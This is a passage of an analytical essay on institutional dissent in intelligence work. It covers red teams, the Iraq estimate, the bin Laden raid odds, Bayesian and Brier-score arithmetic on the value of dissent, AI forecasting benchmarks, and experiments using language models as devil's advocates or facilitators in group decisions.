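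Haass also suspected that the name made the memos easier to dismiss, since readers expected a red team to be contrary. Zenko agreed that readers had grown used to it. The Red Cell was therefore open to the objection that Yosef Kuperwasser made to Israel's Review Department. Its advantage was that its members chose their subjects and did not have to contradict anything, so readers could not predict a memo's conclusion from the stamp on its cover. The CIA also began to time memos to the president's meetings and travel, because it had learned that the White House would not read about problems that did not yet worry it.

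Zenko's main advice is that the boss must want the red team. Without that support, the team gets neither money nor access, and nobody acts on its findings. At a second Council on Foreign Relations event, he added that a team too far from the organisation gets ignored, while one too close becomes "captured by the institutional culture". He gives the example of a Federal Aviation Administration team that repeatedly smuggled weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in the years before September 2001. Its members told their superiors, who did very little, even though the team had visible proof of a kind that critics of a strategic assessment can almost never offer.

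Much of Zenko's evidence comes from people who run red teams or asked for them, and who have reason to think well of them. His conclusions are still modest. He says red teams are "never determinative", and that leaders who don't intend to listen should not appoint one, because staff notice when a boss ignores the findings.

### The Pentagon's case for a link with al-Qaeda

The leaders of the Defense Department fully met Zenko's first condition in 2002, because they wanted a challenge and listened to it. Douglas Feith, the department's under secretary for policy, had set up the Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group after the September 11 attacks to study connections between terrorist groups and states. By the summer of 2002, his staff were arguing in a briefing that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a "mature, symbiotic relationship". The intelligence agencies thought there had been contacts but saw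 much less cooperation than Feith's staff did.

Feith's staff briefed Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, on 8 August and Tenet a week later. On 16 September they briefed Hadley, then deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice-president's chief of staff. In one slide, the staff accused the intelligence agencies of "fundamental problems" in assessing the evidence. They claimed the agencies demanded proof fit for a courtroom, underestimated how carefully Iraq and al-Qaeda would hide their dealings, and assumed a secular government would not work with Islamists. The staff left this slide out when they briefed Tenet, whose analysts were best able to answer it.

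The last of the three criticisms was fair, because enemies do sometimes cooperate against a third party and analysts should not rule it out. The point about hiding is more dangerous, because analysts can take a lack of evidence as a sign that two parties are skilled at concealing an alliance. Team B had reasoned the same way about Soviet submarine detection. Later inquiries contradicted the briefing. The commission on the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that it had found contacts but no evidence of "a collaborative operational relationship".

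The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Pre-Iraqi War Activities* (2007) found that Feith's office had broken no law but had acted inappropriately. The inspector general objected mainly that the office had given senior officials conclusions at odds with the agencies' consensus without clearly telling them so, and had sometimes presented its work as intelligence. Gary Thomas of Voice of America reported a further finding that the office was predisposed to try to prove the link. According to The Tech's *Pentagon Investigation Into Handling Of War Intelligence Criticizes Officials* (2007), the inspector general's review was the first major one to rebuke Rumsfeld's senior officials for their use of intelligence before the invasion.

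Feith thought it "bizarre" to call the work inappropriate when it was neither illegal nor unauthorised, Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* reports. His successor, Eric Edelman, wrote a long rebuttal, arguing that Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had directed the work (The Washington Times, 2007). In comments on a draft of the review, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (2007) also quoted a Senate finding that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's papers.

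Feith and Edelman were right that officials may question intelligence, and that analysts benefit when they do. But analysts can answer only the questions put to them, and they had no chance to answer a slide that Hadley and Libby saw and Tenet did not. The order from Wolfowitz, who had sat on Team B's panel of advisers, is the clearest evidence in the case that the exercise was captured rather than independent, because the men who wanted the answer also asked the question and picked the staff.

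The briefing's effect is harder to establish. It did not persuade the agencies, and in January 2003 the CIA still described Iraq and al-Qaeda as two independent parties trying to exploit each other. Most of the officials who heard the briefing were already inclined to believe in a link, and it probably made them more confident and gave them more to cite. Red teams normally struggle to get a hearing, but this one reached the White House within six weeks of briefing Rumsfeld, largely because its audience welcomed its conclusions.

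### A dissent printed in the Iraq estimate

In September 2002 senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the agencies wrote one in about three weeks. The administration was already arguing publicly for confronting Iraq, so the estimate was more likely to influence Congress than the president. Its main judgments, as Kerr (2004) summarises them in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, were that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

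The nuclear judgment depended heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets, and were right. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) reports that the CIA left these specialists out of its examination of the tubes. "We were trying to prove some things," a CIA analyst told Senate investigators.

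The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research doubted the whole nuclear case against Iraq. It wrote in the estimate that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive weapons programme, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". No one had told the bureau to disagree, and its dissent was the genuine kind that critics of assigned dissent want. It came from professionals with access to secret evidence and appeared under the bureau's name among the estimate's key judgments.

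It made no visible difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, an estimate may carry alternative views in its text or footnotes, but readers take its conclusions as the official position. Zenko says that most policymakers never read the footnotes. A White House official said in July 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the entire estimate. The public version, released a few days after the secret one, mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It did not reveal that these specialists included the government's centrifuge experts, or that the State Department's analysts doubted there was a nuclear programme.

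The dissent was also too narrow to undermine the case for war. The bureau agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a senator who fully accepted its dissent could still have voted to invade. No one in the agencies argued for the correct answer on those weapons, so multiple advocacy would not have helped. An assigned devil's advocate could have challenged the claim that Iraq had them, which the genuine dissenters did not do.

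In its July 2004 conclusions, which OnTheIssues (2004) reprints, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major judgments in the estimate on Iraq's weapons were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. It blamed a "group think" that led analysts to presume Iraq had active weapons programmes, so strongly that the agencies did not use their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. The Red Cell had existed for a year by October 2002, when the estimate was issued. The committee thought CIA managers should also have played devil's advocate themselves and made their analysts listen to dissenters.

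A devil's advocate who had only read the estimate would probably have achieved little. Much of what the agencies believed about mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence was questioning him, and the CIA's analysts had not interviewed him. The signs that his evidence was weak were in his file and in the doubts of a few officers who knew about him. An advocate would have needed permission to see that file and enough time to ask for it, which the three-week deadline made unlikely.

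Even then, somebody had to listen. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported the committee's finding that analysts had discarded information that did not fit. Its chairman, Pat Roberts, an ally of the administration, admitted that Congress might not have authorised force if it had been given correct information. That suggests an accurate estimate could have mattered. It doesn't show that adding a devil's advocate's annex to an inaccurate estimate would have helped, since an expert dissent in the key judgments made no difference.

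The second major inquiry, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb and known as the WMD Commission, reported in March 2005 and put less weight on appointed critics. In the report's *Analysis* chapter, the commissioners were most troubled that analysts had difficulty stating their assumptions, explaining their logic and identifying what they did not know. They wanted competitive analysis to be routine, with new "Mission Managers" who would bring out disagreements between the agencies and make sure finished papers explained the reasons for them. They recognized that a manager with strong opinions might suppress disagreement, so they said managers should act mostly as facilitators. They also conceded that two studies had called for competitive analysis in 1996, with little result.

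In July 2004 the CIA's John McLaughlin, who was about to take over temporarily from Tenet, said "We get it" and announced that all future estimates would be reviewed from a devil's-advocate perspective (Toledo Blade, 2004). Thirty years earlier, Colby's staff had spent months trying to decide whether to do this for some estimates.

### The odds that bin Laden was at home

Officials still remembered the intelligence failure over Iraq in the spring of 2011, when the CIA believed it had found bin Laden in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial: analysts had followed a courier there and noticed a tall man who walked in the courtyard but never left, and no one had a photograph of his face. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

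Several groups estimated the probability that the man was bin Laden. Kay reports in *The Point Of Probabilities* that the CIA's team leader was 95 per cent certain, most of the others were at about 80, and some were at 40 or lower. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman attributes the lowest figures to a CIA red team. He pointed out in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) that such a team is "skeptical on purpose", so a listener should interpret its number with that in mind.

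A last review took place days before the raid. *Manhunt*, by the journalist Peter Bergen, traces it to Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, who thought that analysts with no part in the hunt should look at the evidence. Leiter told John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, that they would not want a future commission like the one on Iraq to find that nobody had red-teamed the case. The new group's estimates ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent.

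Obama later complained that the discussion had given him probabilities that "disguised uncertainty" instead of useful information. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that anyone can condense a range of probabilities into a single figure, which is clearer and serves the decision just as well. For example, a president who gives equal weight to estimates of 95, 80 and 40 per cent should act as if the chance were about 72 per cent. If he gives the red team's 40 half weight because the team was trying to be sceptical, the figure is 78. Without the red team's estimate, it would be about 88.

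A red team's estimate helps the president only if he knows what the number means. A deliberately sceptical group may report what it believes after looking hard for weaknesses, or it may report the lowest figure it can defend. A sincere estimate deserves full weight, but the lowest defensible figure is advocacy, and averaging it with real estimates pulls the result down for no good reason. The figures Obama heard also depended on the same evidence, so the spread among them reflected different readings of that evidence rather than new facts.

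A lower probability could change the decision only if it was too low to justify the risk of the raid. For Leiter, 40 per cent was high enough. He told the president that even the low end of his team's range was far better than anything the government had had in ten years. Obama called the odds fifty-fifty, more pessimistic than any of the averages above, and approved the raid the next morning. If he was willing to act on even odds, the late review could hardly have stopped him.

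The final review might have affected how Obama acted, since doubt about who was in the house was a good reason to send men who could identify bin Laden instead of bombing it. But Obama had set aside a large bombing raid weeks earlier, when the doubts were already familiar. The timing and Leiter's own argument suggest that the review mostly protected the decision-makers against the charge of repeating the Iraq mistake. It still did so honestly, since officials who only wanted cover would have preferred a higher estimate. If the man in the compound had been someone else, investigators would have found that Obama went ahead despite a recent document putting the chance that it was bin Laden as low as 40 per cent.

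The teaching notes for Zenko's book, on the Council on Foreign Relations site, treat the episode as a success for red teaming. The raid succeeded, but the most confident estimate was the closest to the truth, and the sceptics moved the average away from it. The case shows how easily people credit a good outcome to every procedure that came before it. It can't show that the sceptics were badly calibrated, because it is only one case and events with a 40 per cent chance happen often.

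### The legal duty and its present condition

Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty between the two Iraq inquiries. The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies, and three of its sections deal with the quality of analysis:

- Section 1017 requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'", of their information and conclusions.
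- Section 1019 requires a reviewer who takes no part in writing a finished paper to examine such papers regularly. The reviewer should check, among other things, whether they separate evidence from assumptions and include alternative analyses where appropriate.
- Section 1020 requires the director to name someone to whom analysts in the director's own office can take complaints of bias or political pressure.

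These sections were still in the Act after Congress last amended it in December 2025. Section 1017 requires agencies to conduct alternative analysis only "as appropriate". It does not specify any subject that must be challenged, give challengers a right to raw intelligence or require anyone to answer them. The founding rules of Israel's Review Department were stronger on access and on the choice of subjects. Section 1019 goes further than Section 1017 because its reviewer must work regularly and stay out of production, but the reviewer examines finished papers, usually after the decision has been made.

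The duty also depends on the director's office, which has shrunk. Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) reports that President Trump cut back the office as part of wider reductions, and quotes a critic who believes that all the gains made since 2001 are gone. This is a sweeping judgment from an opponent of the cuts. Complaints that the office was bloated long predate this administration. The remaining staff may even have more authority over analysis. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that the office's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining powers in October 2026, although the office's relations with the CIA and the White House were still tense.

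Genuine dissenters have had more to fear. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the estimates. Weeks earlier the council had contradicted the president by judging that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. Gabbard's office said it was removing politics from intelligence. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from a campaign of firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs.

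The CIA has also looked for bias in its old work. In February 2026 its director, John Ratcliffe, withdrew several papers from before he took office, which the CIA presented as a defence of objectivity. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) found the analysis strong in one of them, on women in violent white-supremacist movements. Correcting bad papers is legitimate, and section 1019 provides for reviews of that kind. But when an agency's head withdraws papers on subjects that the president's supporters dislike, analysts may conclude that some answers are safer than others, whether or not the papers deserved to be withdrawn.

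An assigned role should be most useful under such conditions, but the public does not know whether the CIA still has a Red Cell. Zenko described it as active in 2015. In *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (The Cipher Brief, September 2026), Ovelmen and other former officials drew on the Red Cell's experience and urged the country not to "sit back and wait to be surprised". One of his co-authors, Maria Langan-Riekhof, was the council's vice-chair until Gabbard dismissed her. The 2004 Act does not mention the Red Cell, so a CIA director could close it without breaking the law or telling the public.

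## Whether a dissenter who is usually wrong is worth keeping

One former head of Israel's Review Department argued that being right once would justify the office. American officials made a similar argument in the late 1970s, when asked what would happen if the government abolished the Strategic Warning Staff. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* quotes their reply, which called the staff a devil's advocate and the intelligence chief's "insurance" against another Pearl Harbor. Critics answer that a dissenter who is usually wrong teaches readers to ignore dissent, even when it is right.

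### What a dissent adds

No intelligence service publishes how often its assessments are seriously wrong or how often its critics object, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 5 per cent of assessments are seriously wrong, and the review office dissents from half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the sound ones. In 100 assessments it will dissent 12 times on average, rightly in 2.5 cases and wrongly in 9.5.

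Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an assessment is wrong once the office has dissented:

P(wrong, given a dissent) = (0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 21%

The numerator is the share of all assessments that are wrong and draw a dissent, and the denominator is the share that draw a dissent, whether right or wrong. This office's dissents are wrong about four times in five, yet a dissent makes an error four times as likely as it seemed before. Its silence is also informative, since 2.5 of the 88 assessments it lets pass are wrong, or about 3 per cent.

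A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the chance of error multiplied by the loss it would avert. After a dissent, when the chance of error is 21 per cent, a minister should therefore act if the precaution costs less than 21 per cent of that loss. In the invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise, suppose an unexpected attack would cause a loss of 100 units, and calling up the reserves costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Without the office, the minister has no reason to call them up, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of only 5, less than the cost of the call-up. Over 100 such assessments the country loses 500. If the minister calls up the reserves at every dissent, the country spends 120 on call-ups and loses 250 in the attacks that the office missed. The total is 370, so the office saves 130 even though it is usually wrong.

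The office doesn't change the decision on very cheap or very expensive precautions. Photographs that cost 1 unit and would also prevent the loss are worth ordering even when the office is silent, and a measure that costs 30 isn't worth taking even when the office objects. The saving also depends on what calling up the reserves achieves. If the call-up prevents only half the loss, the office saves 5 units before salaries. It may save nothing if the neighbour takes the call-up for preparation to attack and strikes first.

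### An office that must always object

If the rules require the office to dissent every time, it objects to wrong and sound assessments alike, so the chance of error after a dissent is still 5 per cent. The same is true of an office that objects at random.

The insurance argument has a serious problem, because an office that objects to everything will object to every mistaken war. It easily meets the standard of being right once, although a minister learns nothing from its dissent. The standard has to include how often the office objects when nothing is wrong. A warning also differs from insurance in that it helps only if somebody acts on it in time, whereas insurance pays out automatically after a loss.

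A compulsory dissent can still inform readers through its arguments. Suppose the office always objects but can make a strong case against half of the wrong assessments and only a tenth of the sound ones. When it makes a strong case, the chance that the assessment is wrong is again 21 per cent. But this helps only if readers can tell a strong case from a weak one and strong cases are harder to make against sound assessments. If, as Yoni Hertz complained of Israeli analysis, a capable writer can argue either side equally well, the chance stays near 5 per cent even when the case is strong.

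### Other numbers

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situation | Assessments that are wrong | Office objects to wrong / sound ones | Dissents per 100 | Of these, right | Chance of error after a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 5% | 50% / 10% | 12 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Errors are rarer | 1% | 50% / 10% | 10.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Errors are commoner | 20% | 50% / 10% | 18 | 10 | 56% |
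| Half as many false dissents | 5% | 50% / 5% | 7.3 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Same skill, quicker to object | 5% | 80% / 33% | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Same skill, slower to object | 5% | 20% / 1.7% | 2.6 | 1 | 38% |
| Must always object | 5% | 100% / 100% | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The rows for a quicker and a slower office use a model from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, use it to describe a cycle in American intelligence in which the agencies' readiness to warn changes but their skill does not. After a missed attack, critics push the agencies to warn more readily. The agencies then get a reputation for false alarms and become slower to warn, until they miss something again.

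How readily an office should object depends on what the precautions cost. If calling up the reserves costs 10 units, the office in the starting example saves 130, the one quicker to object about 47 and the slower one 74. If it costs 5, the quicker office saves the most, at 223, compared with 190 for the starting office and 87 for the slower one. An office that warns of invasion should therefore object more readily when the available precautions are cheap, and whoever sets it up should tell it roughly what they cost.

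### Readers who have heard it before

These calculations assume that the minister acts on every worthwhile dissent, which the critics doubt. Hospital alarms are the best-studied comparison. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies showing that 80 to 99 per cent of these alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and staff silence them, ignore them or respond slowly. In the starting example, 79 per cent of the office's dissents are false, which is about the same as the lowest rate for the alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts, and reported that some nurses deliberately switched alarms off.

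However, nurses can hear more alarms in a shift than a minister receives dissents in a year, and much of the harm comes from interruption and volume. Disaster warnings are a closer comparison because they are rarer, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Behavioral Fatigue* describes many reports of people who died in wildfires, hurricanes or mudslides because they had stopped evacuating after several false alarms. But Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, note that only some research on tornado warnings finds this effect, and that people continue to obey tsunami warnings although many prove false. They think trust in the institution and how it explains a warning matter more than the number of false alarms.

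Their own results show how many false alarms a rare disaster can justify. They applied a cost and loss calculation like the one above to volcanoes, using forecasts from a machine-learning model based on seismic data. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, acting on the forecasts would have prevented about 90 per cent of the avoidable losses but caused 40 false alarms. The calculation covers a single eruption and assumes that people obey every warning. A false alarm also costs far less when it closes a mountain path than when it mobilises an army.

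A minister can reasonably give less weight to an office's dissents after a run of wrong ones. Even if the office works exactly as in the starting example, there is about a 10 per cent chance that its first ten dissents will all be wrong, so the minister cannot tell from such a run whether the office is useful or objects at random. A minister who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think the random office about six times as likely as the useful one. The next dissent should then suggest only a 7 per cent chance that the judgment it disputes is wrong, which is too low to justify calling up the reserves for 10 units.

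Readers who discount dissents more than the evidence warrants lose some of the office's value. If each false alarm makes the minister a tenth less likely to act on the next dissent, the chance that the minister acts on the first correct one is about 72 per cent. If each false alarm halves the minister's willingness to act, that chance is 34 per cent. The minister also wastes less on false alarms, so a partly ignored office still does some good. The larger danger is that the minister stops believing other people's warnings too, as Israel's chief of staff did in 1973.

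Ministers have a further reason to hold back. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that someone who acts on a warning that does not come true visibly loses political capital and reputation. A country may be better off responding to four false alarms in order to catch one attack, but the minister who ordered the call-ups may be out of office after the second. Stating the odds in the dissent itself would help, because a month without war refutes a paper that predicted war but not one that put the chance at one in five. Ardid and colleagues similarly recommend presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because people lose faith fastest in warnings that sound like predictions.

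### Why counting successes misleads

Secrecy and selective memory usually prevent anyone from counting how often an office was right, which would be the obvious way to settle the dispute. A historian who learns of the 2.5 correct dissents but none of the 9.5 false ones will think the office infallible. A count also needs a rule for deciding whether a dissent was right. For example, the Review Department's warnings of September 2023 correctly predicted a confrontation with Hamas but did not predict an invasion.

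Hindsight distorts judgments of what the office and the analysts should have known. Tetlock and Mellers review evidence that people who learn of an event exaggerate how clearly they saw it coming, and that they judge decisions by their outcomes rather than by the care taken in making them. After a disaster, people treat a vague dissent as foresight and a reasonable estimate of a 5 per cent chance as foolish.

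A warning that deters an attack also counts as a false alarm. In the starting example, suppose this happens in half of the cases where the office is right. The office will then seem to be right about 1.25 times in 12, or 10 per cent of the time, although the true figure is still 21 per cent. If nobody listened to the office, the attacks would go ahead and all its correct warnings would count as successes. Its record may therefore look worse as it gets better at persuading people.

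### Better ways to keep score

The simplest improvement is for analysts and critics each to write down, before the event, how likely they think it is, and for somebody to score them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the analysts put the chance of war in a given year at 5 per cent and the critic puts it at 20, the analysts score 0.0025 and the critic 0.04 if there is peace. If there is war, the analysts score 0.9025 and the critic 0.64. The critic therefore scores slightly worse than the analysts in most years, when there is peace, but much better in a year of war.

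The Brier score, where lower is better, also discourages exaggeration. A critic who believes the chance is 20 per cent and writes 20 can expect a score of 0.16. If the critic writes 60 to get attention, the expected score doubles to 0.32. Scoring would therefore give an assigned dissenter a reason to report what they think.

A Brier score doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does, though, so it is a poor way to judge an office that exists to prevent rare disasters. In the starting example, somebody who always says 5 per cent has an average score of 0.0475. Somebody who says 21 per cent after each dissent and 3 per cent otherwise scores about 0.044, which is only 7 per cent better, even though the same information cut the country's losses by 26 per cent.

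Changes in the main assessment show whether the critics had any influence. Analysts would record their probability before and after reading the challenge, and a reviewer would later score both. This method suits the view that the critic's job is to make others think, since it does not depend on the critic's own forecast. It would also show when critics had made an estimate worse, as Team B's panel on missile accuracy did.

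Choosing at random which papers to challenge would show what the challenge itself achieved. Comparing challenged papers with the rest is otherwise badly misleading, because critics pick the papers that look weak. In the starting example, 21 per cent of the challenged assessments are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the others, so a careless reader might conclude that challenge causes errors. If a service drew lots instead, the two groups would be alike apart from the challenge. Managers could still order a challenge to any paper they thought dangerous and leave that paper out of the comparison. Analysts should learn the result of the draw before they start writing, so that any extra care they take because they expect a critic counts as part of the effect.

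Even this design could not measure whether challenge prevents disasters. If challenge cut the rate of serious error from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, a service would need about 900 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The service could learn much sooner whether challenged papers state their assumptions more clearly, change their probabilities or lead to new collection orders.

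Forecasting tournaments routinely score recorded probabilities. Psychologists have assigned dissent at random in the laboratory, but there seems to be no public record of an intelligence service doing so for its real papers. The evidence that services collect is mostly opinion. A CIA study of the national estimates in 1977 examined one use of a devil's advocate and found it "very useful", but that does not show that the estimate became more accurate. In 2011 Tetlock and Mellers wrote that nobody knew how accurate the American agencies were or how much they could improve. Mandel and Tetlock's *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) still found the profession's standards only loosely based on the science of judgment.

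The agencies have a motive not to publish a record of their forecasts, because it would give their critics more to attack. Tetlock and Mellers therefore want the rival camps to agree beforehand on predictions that would test their views. If Team B and the agencies had each written down in 1976 how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have by 1984, both would have known by then how accurate they were.

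### Forecasters as a rival check

A government could also skip the dissenter and ask good forecasters for a probability. Forecasters have no duty to disagree, so a figure far from the analysts' own is informative in itself. A minister can also use their track records to judge how much weight to give them.

Scott Alexander, a writer who follows the field, estimates that a team of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. AI systems now do about as well for much less money. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led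 by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual program. A team of all 274 programs did much worse than the best ten, losing to the professionals by 12 points, so adding more opinions does not remove the need to choose good ones.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 trailed superforecasters in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024.

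A forecaster can score well without being a good check on the consensus. Some of ForecastBench's questions come with the current price from a prediction market, which is itself a collective forecast. *The copier line* calculates that, on these questions, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Similarly, a forecaster who repeats an intelligence service's 5 per cent estimate every year will score well and never warn anyone. A minister should therefore ask how much a forecaster improves on the prevailing assessment.

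The questions are also easier than a minister's. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, because a minister, unlike someone forecasting football, has to allow for adversaries who plant false reports about their intentions. Ministers also want answers to conditional questions, such as what will happen if the army mobilises. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that nobody has measured how well they isolate the effect of a policy. Human and AI forecasters also keep underestimating what AI can do. In the summer of 2026 they gave it a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems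 in mathematics, within the year, and it did.

Rare disasters are the hardest test. Surprise attacks, for example, happen too seldom for anyone to learn quickly whether a forecaster who gave a 2 per cent chance should have said 10. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

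Forecasters also answer only the questions that somebody asks. In September 2023 a good forecaster might have given a useful probability that Hamas would overrun the army's positions around Gaza within a month, but an intelligence service that was sure Hamas wanted quiet had little reason to ask. A review office could look for the neglected possibility, argue for it and turn it into a question with a deadline, then leave forecasters with good records to estimate the probability.

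## AI as devil's advocate in human decisions

Israel's two-person Review Department could not have written a serious challenge to every assessment. A language model can write one in seconds, without the career risk that human dissenters can face. Researchers have therefore tried using models as devil's advocates in group discussions since 2024.

Their papers report three kinds of result that are easy to confuse. A critic may make people talk more, change their minds, or lead them to better decisions. In the invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise, a critic might discuss the evidence at length with an analyst who rightly expects an attack and change the analyst's mind, which would make the decision worse.

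### Arguing against a machine's recommendation

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Participants read a criminal defendant's profile and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years. They then saw the prediction of a machine-learning model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and predicted again. The majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

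The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the cases that the groups judged, it was correct for 37.5 per cent of these defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others.

Some groups had no critic, and each of the others had one of four versions of a critic based on GPT-3.5. The critic argued against either RiskComp's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short objections at the start or joined the discussion and replied whenever someone defended the view it opposed.

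Only the critic that attacked RiskComp and replied throughout significantly improved the accuracy of decisions. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for a right-or-wrong answer is at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for this gain is weak (p = 0.047). The researchers compared four critics with the control groups on three measures, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 46 per cent of the time. Neither critic of the majority had a significant effect.

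Chiang and colleagues also tested whether groups relied on RiskComp appropriately, following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. None of the critics made groups significantly less likely to follow wrong recommendations. The improvement in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, rather than those it assessed least accurately. The critic had RiskComp's recommendation but no information about its training, much like a devil's advocate who reads an estimate without seeing the evidence behind it.

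The experiment gives less reason to worry that a critic will do harm. RiskComp was right in about 56 per cent of cases, so a critic that always attacked it argued for the wrong answer more often than not. The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp still made the most accurate decisions. They wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic, but they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did. People's satisfaction with a discussion is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their decision.

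### A facilitator that sometimes objects

The largest improvement in decisions comes from an experiment in which the model did more than object. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The task was a hidden profile, a problem in which members must pool what they know to find the right answer. For each candidate, every member had the same four facts, plus two that no other member had.

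In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation but was not given the candidates' ratings. After each message, it scored from 0 to 100 how much each of three interventions would help: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing for another candidate because the group was agreeing too fast. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message making that intervention. Some groups received these messages in the shared chat, while in others each member had a private facilitator.

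| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three members chose the best candidate | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Privately held facts mentioned about the best candidate, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

This is a large gain, and it did not come from talking more, since all the groups sent similar numbers of messages. The devil's advocate's effect cannot be separated from that of the summaries, because nearly every participant with a facilitator received a summary and most also received an objection. The summaries could have produced most of the gain.

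The measure of success also favours agreement, because a group in which two members chose the best candidate and the third did not counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and sent nearly 60 per cent more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter to join a majority that was already right. That is useful on a hiring committee, but it is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's role, which is to challenge the majority.

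The groups also began in disagreement, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the experiment did not test the situation of October 1973, when nearly everyone favoured the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues suggest that aligning members' initial preferences would make the task harder. They also cite an earlier experiment by Alsobay and colleagues in which a model acting as facilitator increased information sharing but did not reliably improve decisions. The model did about as well as participants given the facilitator's job.

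### Passing on a junior member's objection

A model can also voice an objection for someone who is afraid to raise it. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed a system that rewords a member's private dissent and posts it as its own. This differs from assigned dissent because someone in the group holds the view. In principle, the group can use a genuine dissenter's knowledge while giving that person the same protection as someone assigned to disagree.

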